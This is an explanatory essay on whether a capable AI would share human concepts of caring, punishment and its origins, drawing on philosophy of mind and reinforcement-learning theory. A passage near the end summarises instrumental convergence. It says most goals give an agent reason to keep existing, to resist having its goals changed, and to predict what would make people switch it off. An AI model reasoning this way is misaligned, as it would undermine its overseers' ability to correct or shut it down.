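# Whether an artificial intelligence could understand caring, punishment and its own origins

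## The question, and what it means to have a concept

People explain one another using concepts such as caring, valuing, punishment, promising, and having parents or a maker. Philosophers of mind and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very capable machine would share these concepts. Some expect any sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at them, since people are part of the world it has to deal with. Others suspect that these concepts make sense only to someone living a human life, and that a machine could be very good at its work without having any of them. The two sides disagree partly about machines and partly about what it means to have a concept.

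Suppose a company puts a machine in charge of a factory and gives it one goal, to produce as many units a week as it can. The machine sets the speed of the line, orders parts and schedules shifts. It receives camera footage, sensor readings and messages from staff. Does it know what the workers care about? Does it value anything itself, including output? If the owners cut its computing power after a bad week, would it know that this was a punishment rather than a fault in the supply? Does it know who built it? Two engineers examining the same machine could give different answers, because the answers depend heavily on what counts as knowing what a punishment is.

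The machine in this example is a strong AI in the now common sense that it is at least as capable as people across most tasks. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (Dorobantu, 2024) uses the phrase in roughly this way, for a hypothetical advanced machine. The philosopher John Searle had earlier used it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and that the program explains how human thinking works. He contrasted this with "weak AI", the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Even if a machine outperformed every human factory manager, that would not show whether the strong AI thesis is true.

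### What it takes to have a concept

Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, but philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, list the main options: representations in the mind, rather like words in an inner language; abilities; or abstract objects, the meanings that words express. For a machine, the pressing and more practical question is what it must be able to do before anyone should credit it with a concept.

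On one view, having a concept means being able to sort things by it, so to have the concept of a tree is to be able to tell trees from everything else. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), remarks that psychologists routinely assume this test without comment. It works well for concepts close to perception, such as red or tree, but badly for others. Nobody sorts the world into things that are "and" and things that are not. Punishment is also a difficult case, because a fine and a fee can take the same amount of money from the same person, and the difference between them isn't visible.

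Another answer is that having a concept means being able to draw inferences with it. In Fodor's example, anyone who has the concept of a tree will accept that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. The philosopher Robert Brandom, quoted in Wanderer's *Parrots*, argued for this answer by asking what separates a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. His answer is that the person, unlike the parrot, can reason with the remark. She can conclude from "that's red" that the thing has a colour and that it is not green, and she can give reasons for having said it.

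Fodor rejects both answers. If having a concept means drawing all the inferences that involve it, then no two people share a concept, since everyone has some eccentric belief about nearly everything. If it means drawing only some of them, there has to be a principled way to separate inferences that hold because of the concept from those that merely happen to be true, and he thinks nobody has found one. In his view, having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs *as such*. Even if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals is not thereby thinking about dogs as dogs.

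The qualification "as such" matters for the factory. The machine might have a variable for "stations whose speed drops after two o'clock" that picks out exactly the tired workers, even though the machine doesn't represent them as tired or as workers. But the qualification doesn't provide a test, so an engineer would still have to look at what the machine infers about the workers to find out whether it thinks of them as workers. Fodor could reply that these inferences are evidence of a concept, not what having the concept consists in. We can accept that, because anyone judging a machine has to rely on evidence.

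The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a further condition in 1982, which he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Suppose the factory machine can represent "the press is overheating" and "the boiler is leaking" but has no way to represent "the press is leaking". Then it has only two alarms and lacks the concepts of a press and of leaking.

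How demanding the generality constraint is depends on how it is read. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, identify at least three points on which readings can differ: what sort of ability the thinker needs, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the recombinations the thinker must manage. Ordinary people would probably fail the strictest reading, while the loosest is close to trivial. Evans himself excluded combinations that make no sense (someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime), and he conceded that the constraint may be an ideal which human thought only approximately meets. *The generality of particular thought* likewise defends only a weak version. For machines, the most useful requirement is one that Clapp and Duhau find in the work of the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, that a creature must be able to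 think the thought without any particular stimulus to prompt it. A machine that can consider a leaking press while planning next month's repairs, with no leak in sight, is doing more than detecting leaks.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a language model

A thermostat separates temperatures below its set point from the rest quite reliably, so by the sorting test alone it has a concept of cold. Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", and answers that any theory with that consequence is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. A milder conclusion is that the thermostat passes the weakest test and fails the others. It closes a switch in response to the cold but draws no conclusion from it, and it cannot represent that the cellar is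 cold or that this room was cold yesterday.

A chess program does much better within its sixty-four squares. It can represent any piece on any square, including positions that no game has ever reached, and its search works out what would follow from each move. But it cannot recombine its representations to represent anything off the board, such as that the bishop is wooden or that the opponent is tired. Its play can also suggest representations it doesn't have. Margolis and Laurence report an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which it makes sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents this. The sentence describes a pattern in the moves. "It wants to keep the workers happy" could likewise be true of the factory machine merely as a description of a pattern in its behavior.

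A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict human text and then to behave as an assistant. Judging only by their words, current models pass all these tests. They can tell a description of a fine from a description of a fee, explain why punishing someone presupposes that the person did something, and use both ideas in a new story.

Searle's argument is the classic reason for denying that a machine understands, even when it answers well. He imagines himself in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program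 is never enough for understanding.

Some critics reply that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This response assumes that a system inside a person cannot understand what the person does not, which his critics deny. Others would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which is closer to the factory machine. Searle answers that some of the symbols would then come from the camera, but the man would still not understand them. His claim that good answers alone do not prove understanding is more defensible. Good answers would still matter greatly to the factory. The answers in Searle's story are perfect, and a machine that gave such answers could predict which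 workers were about to strike even if it understood nothing in his sense.

Asking the machine about its concepts also has limits. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), an essay on how far an advanced AI's concepts would resemble human ones, notes that we normally learn how other people divide up the world by asking them. This works only if whoever we ask is honest, has a language, and already divides up the world roughly as we do.

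### Tracking, understanding and valuing

Much of the disagreement eases once we distinguish the separate achievements that "knowing about" the workers can involve. An example is the thought "the worker is in pain", about a woman at station seven with an injured wrist.

The machine *tracks* her pain if some variable inside it varies with the pain, whether or not the machine can reason about it. A thermostat tracks temperature in this sense. The machine's variable might rise when she slows down and favours her left hand, and the machine might respond by sending her fewer parts.

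The machine *understands* that she is in pain if it can use the concept of pain to infer, explain and predict, including in new cases. It could work out that a painkiller would help her through the shift without healing the wrist, or that she may hide the injury for fear of losing hours. It could apply the same concept to a visitor who trips on the stairs. This standard concerns how the machine uses the concept, and Searle would say that a machine could meet it without any real understanding.

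To *value* her being free of pain is to treat it as a reason to act, for its own sake. Slowing the line because injured workers make faulty units does not qualify. The test is whether the machine would still do something about her pain if it did not affect output.

Understanding and valuing do not always go together. A torturer understands pain well but does not value its absence, while a toddler who brings a blanket to a crying parent may value the parent's comfort while barely understanding what is wrong. How far the two can be separated in machines is disputed. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies that a machine could understand a great deal about people and value none of it. Philosophers such as John Haugeland and Margaret Boden, however, have tied the question of machine minds to whether anything matters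 to a machine.

### How machines come by their concepts

In reinforcement learning, a system receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that links situations and goals to actions, so that actions followed by a higher reward become more likely. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) uses a version simple enough to follow by hand. The agent's memory is a network of nodes. Starting from an observation, the agent follows links until it reaches an action, and the chance of taking a link is its weight divided by the total weight of all the links leaving that node. Every weight starts at 1. If a node has nine links, each has a one in nine chance of being taken. A reward of 1 raises the weight of the link just used to 2, and its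 chance to two in ten. The procedure does not depend on what the observations are about. In the factory, the reward would be based on finished units and would not include workers or pain.

Concepts of a sort can still emerge. Ried and colleagues gave their agents 27 objects, labelled only with numbers, and six experiments to predict, such as hanging an object from a spring or dropping it in a bucket of water. Three hidden variables, mass, charge and size, each determined the outcomes of two experiments. Agents with direct links from objects to predictions could only memorise which answers earned a reward. Agents with a middle layer of nine nodes came to use those nodes as labels for the hidden values, such as "heavy". When tested on generalisation, they did significantly better than chance, while the simpler agents could not generalise. The designers helped by providing exactly one node for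 each of the three values of the three variables. Even so, the agents formed something like a concept of mass because mass was useful for more than one prediction. A reward-trained factory machine might likewise form a concept of fatigue if it helped to predict both breakages and absences.

A language model encounters human concepts differently from an agent trained on reward alone. In pretraining, the network reads a large amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to make the one that actually came next more probable. To predict the next line of a court report or a letter of apology, it helps to keep track of who wronged whom. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, with rewards that come from people's judgments or from automatic checks. The model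 therefore encounters the many ways people use the concept of punishment before it pursues any goal of its own, whereas an agent trained on reward alone encounters only its own losses. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a human language simply is learning the concepts in it, and treats this as partly right. Developers can also combine the two kinds of training, so the factory machine might begin as a language model and only later receive rewards for output.

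### Need not, will not, cannot

People who say that a machine would lack human concepts may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The claim that a machine *need not* have the concept of punishment means that some possible machine could run the factory superbly without it. A machine that does have the concept doesn't refute this, just as a taxi driver who knows Latin doesn't show that taxi drivers need Latin. To refute the claim, one would have to show that the job requires the concept, so that any machine without it would do the job worse.

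The claim that a machine *will not* have the concept is a prediction about the machines people actually build. Dorobantu's subtitle is a prediction of this kind, that AI's virtues will be different from ours, and he points to the unhumanlike direction of current AI development. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a possible reason in its discussion of the chess pawn. Nobody would treat a piece of wood as a pawn without already having the game in mind, so the purpose comes before the concept. If punishment is like a pawn, a machine that takes no part in the practice has little reason to invent the concept. Strong machines that have the concept would refute the prediction, and a few would be enough if the prediction covers all machines. Training on human text is the obvious way the prediction could fail, because a machine that learns the concept from people does not have to invent it.

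The claim that a machine *cannot* have the concept is the strongest one, and a single counterexample, however contrived, would refute it. Searle's version is narrower than many people assume. He allows that a machine with the right causal powers could understand, and denies only that running the right program is enough. Anyone who defends a "cannot" claim must also say what would count as having the concept. A critic who thinks it requires feeling pain won't be persuaded by any amount of correct inference about pain.

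If machines cannot have a concept, they will not have it, but a machine that does not need a concept may still have it. The factory machine's training may have given it a concept of punishment long before anyone set it the goal of maximising output, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to argue that it will lack the concept because the goal does not require it. The claim that machines do not need the concept is also hard to refute by observation, because finding machines that have it would not show that they need it. The claim has to be judged by what pursuing the goal requires.

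## Whether pursuing a goal requires concepts of people

Nobody has written the classic statement of the argument that a strong AI need not have concepts such as caring or punishment. Its parts come from philosophy papers and from online discussions of AI, and they fit together like this:

1. Almost any final goal can go with high intelligence.
2. A machine needs to represent only what helps it to achieve its goal.
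3. Knowing what people care about, or what punishing and promising are, helps with some goals and not with others.
4. Therefore a machine could be highly intelligent, and pursue its goal well, without having these concepts.

### Goals and intelligence

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point stands for a possible agent. One agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another's might be to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thinks that agents like these would be easier to build than an AI with human-like values. Neither would have to care about food, injury, offspring or reputation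 for their own sake, as an evolved creature probably would.

He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is possible, and does not claim that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they choose.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Outside these exceptions, he argues, anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. They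 must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive would fail to build such an algorithm, and that neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could produce one. They must even believe that the society could not pursue G itself, however much it wanted to, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature. He acknowledges that the later consequences all follow from the first. They show how much a denier must accept, but they aren't separate reasons for thinking the denier wrong.

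Even if Armstrong's thesis is right, it is about what agents ultimately aim at and does not settle which concepts they have. He defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, including holding conversations, composing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. A superhuman AI would run companies and motivate employees better than anyone. Such a machine could have counting sand as its only final goal, but it would still have to be good with people to meet the definition.

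So the argument depends mostly on the claim that a machine needs to represent only what helps with its goal. One reason to believe this is that indifference works much like a lack of data. Suppose an astronomer on another planet had excellent photographs of Earth but no interest in anything on the ground. She would probably have as little use for the concept of a tree as a colleague with no photographs. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much an indifferent mind can omit before it gets worse at pursuing its goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning have stated that question precisely.

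### What a model can leave out

Many learning agents plan with a model of their surroundings. For each state and action, the model gives an expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. Developers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to what it will use in planning.

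The planning they have in mind works with values. The value of a state, under a given policy, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent can find these values by starting from any guess and repeating one update:

new value of a state = expected reward now + γ × expected old value of the next state

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With enough repetitions, the estimates converge to the policy's true values.

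Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if the update gives the same result under both models for every policy and every function in those sets. A function here is any assignment of numbers to states, such as a guess at their values. The two models may describe the world quite differently, but the agent can use whichever is simpler because every calculation it will perform gives the same result under both.

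How much the agent can leave out depends on the size of the sets. Adding a policy or function can only rule models out, and if the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect description of the environment remains. Grimm and colleagues also bound how quickly this happens. If the agent already knows the rewards, and there are S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the remaining models form a space of at most S × (S × A − m × k) dimensions, which is roughly the number of values still free to vary. With four states, two actions and two policies, the bound drops by eight for each new function and reaches zero at the fourth. If we read each function as a different way of scoring states, an agent that only ever scores them in one way has a lot of freedom in how it models the world, while an agent that might have to score them in any way has none.

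A model that only has to serve one kind of reward can differ from the real environment even more. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) compares models only by the final values they give to policies. Even if a model must give every policy its correct value, more than one model generally does, and an agent that plans perfectly with any of them will find a policy that is also best in the real environment. If a feature never affects the value of any policy, the model can have it behave in any way. Suppose the workers in the factory wear blue or green overalls, and the colour makes no difference to output. The machine's model could have the overalls change colour every hour, and the machine would still run the factory as well as possible.

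Leaving things out of a model can even help an agent. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models and compared training them for value equivalence with training them to predict the next state accurately. The tasks were finding a way through four connected rooms, playing a ball-catching game and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models mostly led to better policies, and in the first set of tests, on the rooms and the catching game, their advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. This is good evidence that an agent with limited capacity does better to learn what its task rewards. None of the tasks involved a person, though, so the experiments don't show how much of human life a model could leave out without making the agent perform worse.

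### A press, two moods and a rest break

A small version of the factory shows how the principle applies to people. Suppose that a press produces one unit per step while it works, and that in each step it has a probability of 0.1 of breaking down. The discount factor is 0.9. When the press is broken, the crew repairs it with some probability q per step, which is 0.9 for contented workers and 0.5 for unhappy ones. Write W for the value of the working state and B for the value of the broken state. Then:

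W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9W + 0.1B)

B = 0.9 × (qW + (1 − q)B)

Solving the two equations for each mood gives these values:

| Crew | Chance of repair per step | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 0.9 | 9.10 | 8.10 |
| Unhappy | 0.5 | 8.59 | 7.03 |

Suppose at first that moods never change and that the machine's only choice is whether to run the press or leave it idle for a step. Idling postpones everything by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9.10 = 8.19 with a contented crew and 0.9 × 8.59 = 7.73 with an unhappy one. Running the press is better in both cases, so a machine that had never detected the workers' moods would run it and lose nothing.

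Strictly, a machine following value equivalence could not ignore mood here, because mood changes the values. A machine that merged the two moods would misjudge how much output to expect but still always choose correctly. Value equivalence is enough for choosing well, but it is not always necessary. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues argue that no weaker requirement of the same kind guarantees the best policy unless we have further information about the agent or its environment. In this factory we have that information, because we know that no choice depends on mood.

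The machine now gets one more option, a rest break that takes one step, leaves the press unchanged, and makes an unhappy crew contented for good. While the press is working, giving an unhappy crew a break is worth 0.9 × 9.10 = 8.19, less than the 8.59 for carrying on. When the press is broken, a break for an unhappy crew is worth 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29, more than the 7.03 for never giving one. For a contented crew with a broken press, a break is also worth 7.29, but going without one is worth 8.10. The right decision about a broken press therefore now depends on how the workers feel, so the machine has to track their feelings to maximize output.

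The machine doesn't have to track the workers' unhappiness as a feeling. It could have a variable called "repair speed", with the values 0.9 and 0.5, and a rule that a break sets it to 0.9. Every number above would come out the same. This is tracking in the sense of the previous section, and the machine's choices would give no evidence that it understands that the workers are unhappy.

Repair speed is not enough to choose the best action once crews can be slow for different reasons. Suppose some slow crews are tired, and others are angry about unpaid overtime. Both repair the press with probability 0.5, but a break helps only the tired ones. For an angry crew, a break wastes a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 7.03 = 6.33, compared with 7.03 for continuing the repair. The machine now has to distinguish two kinds of slowness. If it can also pay the overtime, move people between shifts or talk to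 the union, it will have to distinguish more kinds, and these will start to match the reasons people would give for working slowly. Having more options therefore moves even a machine whose only goal is output towards distinctions like ours.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) report an experiment similar to the case of the rest break. Two agents shared a kitchen in a cooking game and earned rewards for the soup they served. The agent under study was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve soup. The agent had no direct information about these speeds, and it was neither designed to work them out nor rewarded specifically for doing so. But at every step it could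 decide which of the two tasks its partner should do.

After training, the researchers fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They tested the agents with 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of an episode, the probes estimated the partner's speeds no better than a baseline fitted to random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. Accuracy was highest in agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the tasks, and significantly lower in agents that had no control over what their partners did. As in the factory, the pressure to remember how fast someone works was strongest where a decision depended on it.

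The agents without control still picked up some information about speed, so the result shows a difference in how strong the pressure to learn it is, not a sharp rule. The probes also recovered only two numbers for each partner. The partners were programs that had to wait a set number of steps between actions, so an agent had no tiredness or resentment to discover behind their slowness. The experiment is good evidence that reward alone can produce a "repair speed" variable. Testing whether reward alone could go further would require partners who are slow for different reasons.

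### A theorem about agents with many goals

The factory machine has a single goal, but much of the case against the "need not" argument comes from thinking about agents that can take on many. A related early result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, think the slogan overstates the result. On their reading, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as orderly as possible follows a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state. That rule could be to do the same thing in every state, which would not count as a model. They also disagree with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that intelligent behaviour can arise without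 internal representations because the world is its own best model.

Their own theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities do not change over time, and the agent always sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of conditions that the agent must bring about in order. Each condition must be met now, at the next step or eventually. The number of conditions is the goal's *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the researchers' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

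They require the agent to be competent, but not perfect. An agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can work out, approximately, how its environment behaves. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone one can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

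√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict the results of its actions. Any agent that meets the conditions must acquire this information to become so capable, however its designers build and train it.

The proof relies on making the agent choose between two predictions. Suppose we want to use an agent's behaviour to estimate the chance that a contented crew repairs the press in one step. We tell the agent either to press a green button and then have at most k successes in 50 repair attempts, or to press a red button and then have more than k. The agent must make all 50 attempts either way, so its only useful decision is which button to press. If k is 10, a competent agent presses red, because a contented crew will almost certainly succeed more than ten times. If k is 49, it presses green. We raise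 k one step at a time and note where the agent switches to green. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is 45 for the contented crew and 25 for the unhappy one. Dividing by 50 gives the repair probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but a large error would make it fail more often than its failure rate allows.

Each attempt adds two conditions to the goal (make the attempt, get the result) and the button adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is then at most about 0.075, which is fairly good. But for a true probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could be this competent and still treat the event as impossible. Reducing the bound to 0.001 for such an event would require the agent to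 be equally reliable on goals of depth 22,000 or so. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. This is a serious gap for the question about people, because if a crew walks out one time in a hundred when a manager breaks a promise, an agent could manage very long tasks in the factory without having learned that this happens.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.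 The agents planned with an explicit learned model, but the recovery procedure had no access to it. The experiment confirms that one can recover a world model from behaviour, but only the proof supports the claim that an agent without a built-in model would come to have one.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the requirement doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, meaning goals that their very next step must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Suppose all actions are equally likely to lead to any given state. Every choice is then as good as every other, so the same choices are perfect whether the probability of reaching that state is 0.01 or 0.99. An agent that looks only one step ahead has to know which action is best, but not how likely the action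 is to work or what happens after that.

### When the state is hidden

Neither a manager nor a machine with cameras can see a worker's mood directly. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything, and left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random.

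The estimate is less accurate when the agent randomises, but it is still useful. For the same 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons every time would pick the better one half the time, and its choices would give no information about the probability. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each offering only two alternative sequences, are enough, at least for agents that do not randomise and can see the full state.

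More surprisingly, the result also holds when states are hidden from the agent. Even in the extreme case where every state looks the same to it, its choices reveal how the hidden states behave. Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first action. It only needs to know which button gives it better odds. The goals also refer to the real states, not to what the agent sees, so it can achieve a goal without ever knowing it.

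The theorem can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, the agent can achieve such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about what produces its observations. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

How much a machine must learn about people depends partly on whether any of its goals are about people. Suppose its owners define its goals by readings, such as units counted at the gate, minutes of downtime and the number of staff who badge in. Even a very wide range of such goals might force it to learn only how one reading leads to another. But if someone can set it the goal of having a crew that is actually contented, and can check this in a way the machine doesn't control, the machine will have to learn what contentment depends on.

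*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is about a related case, an agent that has to do well in a family of environments that share a structure but differ in some hidden factor. The agent is not told which environment it is in and observes only its own history, so it has to infer the hidden factor from experience and keep what it learns in memory. A machine that the owners moved from factory to factory would be in this position with each new crew. The cooking agent was in the same position with each new partner, and Mon-Williams and colleagues found the partner's speeds in its memory.

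### One goal or many

The theorems and the value equivalence results are compatible because they describe different agents. The value equivalence results apply to an agent with one kind of reward, which can ignore nearly everything except what affects that reward. The theorems apply to an agent that must be ready for a wide range of goals, which has to learn nearly everything because it can't predict what will matter. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from terminology. As Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, researchers use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a policy that contains predictions only implicitly, and a model in any of these senses can omit aspects of the world that don't serve prediction or decision.

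The "need not" argument therefore holds up well for a machine with a narrow and fixed goal. Nobody will ever ask the factory machine for at most 25 successful repairs in 50 attempts. The simple machine that always ran the press got the best possible output, and it would have made the same choices at any repair speed. One objection is that a large goal breaks up into many smaller ones, such as getting parts delivered, covering absences and preventing a strike, and that a machine able to handle all of these is close to being a general agent. This objection has some force, especially because the proof needs only a small set of goals. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a factory's smaller goals would form such a set.

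The argument is much weaker when applied to an AI with broad competence. A strong AI has to match people across most tasks, and many of those tasks involve other people. Negotiating, teaching, selling, nursing and managing all depend on what others want, expect and resent. Facts about people are therefore useful to a machine that can do these jobs on request, whatever its final goal. A defender of the argument can adopt a narrower definition of intelligence. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning well in every domain, so a machine that was brilliant at counting sand but hopeless with people might still qualify. The argument then succeeds, but its conclusion no longer covers strong AI in the sense relevant here.

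Understanding human concerns may also be useful for more goals than it first appears. Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Most goals that extend into the future give an agent a reason to keep existing and to stop others from changing its goals. Armstrong adds that nearly any agent would benefit from being able to cooperate with agents of similar ability, and from the skills in negotiating, threatening and cajoling that this requires. As long as people can switch off the sand-counting machine, it has a reason to predict what would make them do so. Bostrom even describes situations in which an agent would benefit from changing its own goals so that potential partners could trust it to keep a bargain.

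These considerations weaken the claim that facts about people help with only some goals, but they apply only while people have some power over the machine, and only if it plans far enough ahead for its own survival to matter. A machine counting sand on an uninhabited planet, where nobody could reach it, would have little use for facts about people. A machine can also predict people with as little understanding as it needs to predict repairs. It might have one variable for the risk of being switched off and a list of things that raise that risk, but no information about why people mind them.

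### From predicting people to a concept of a person

Even if a machine has to learn in detail how the people around it behave, that would not amount to having a concept of a person. Understanding requires the machine to reason with what it has learned, and a policy can contain information that the machine never reasons with. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan, and they decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

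A complete model of transitions can also leave out which of two things causes the other. If two features of a state change together in a single step, the transition probabilities are generally consistent with either one causing the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent could handle every new goal in a familiar environment without knowing which is the cause. In the factory, it might know exactly how often bad moods and slow work appear together without knowing whether the moods slow the work or the slow work causes the moods. It would still know what its own actions lead to, which is causal knowledge of a kind. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A machine that had to take over unfamiliar factories would thus have more need to learn why people behave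 as they do than one that stayed in the same factory and received new orders.

Finally, the theorems assume that the list of states is already given. A state could be a bare number, and a model could be a huge table with an entry for what tends to follow state 2,117. Nothing in the table would represent an individual worker. The machine might predict perfectly what happens when the woman at station seven is angry and the man at the press is calm, yet be unable to consider the reverse unless that combination had its own number. It would fail Evans's generality constraint in the same way as the machine with two alarms. But such a table would be impossibly large for a real factory, because a hundred workers with two possible moods each already make more than 10^30 combinations. Any machine that copes with them has to build its states out of reusable parts. Individual workers, each with a mood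 that can change, are an obvious way to do this, but a machine might do just as well with parts for which people have no word.

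## Whether a machine's concepts would match human ones

A machine that deals with a hundred workers has to build its model of them from reusable parts, but the theorems about world models do not require those parts to be moods, grudges or promises. Philosophers had already raised a similar question about human speakers: could two minds have concepts so different that nobody could translate between them?

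### Rabbits, lions and Saturnians

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when she sees another rabbit and when she sees an owl. The speaker says yes to the rabbit and no to the owl. A second translator guesses that the word means "undetached rabbit part" and gets the same answers, since every rabbit has parts attached to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thought meaning consists of nothing beyond observable behaviour. He therefore held that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find.

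Engineers could produce rival translations of a machine's variables in the same way. The variable that rises when the woman at station seven favours her left hand might stand for her pain, or for a brief stage in the life of someone in pain. But Quine's argument applies equally to two English speakers, so it gives no special reason to expect machines' concepts to be stranger than people's. It does undermine the idea that two speakers who give the same answers must have the same concepts.

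Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. On a common reading, this is because words get their sense from the activities and concerns of the creatures that use them, so a lion's words would puzzle us even after we had learned its grammar. A machine that has never been hungry, hurt or in debt is further from human life than a lion is, so its concepts might be even stranger to us. But Wittgenstein did not argue for the remark, and people understand a good deal about lions, including when they are hungry and what makes them attack. A language model also differs from the lion because it starts with human words, though without the life in which people use them.

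Donald Davidson thought that talk of utterly alien concepts makes no sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) treats two people as sharing a conceptual scheme if someone can translate one person's language into the other's. We could then translate no significant part of a language that belonged to a wholly alien scheme, and it is unclear why we would call this a language. To assert something, a speaker needs many precise beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could credit anyone with these without translating their words. Someone might object that we could recognise a language we cannot translate, such as Plutonian, if we could translate Saturnian and the Saturnians could translate Plutonian. Davidson replies that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated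 Saturnian correctly.

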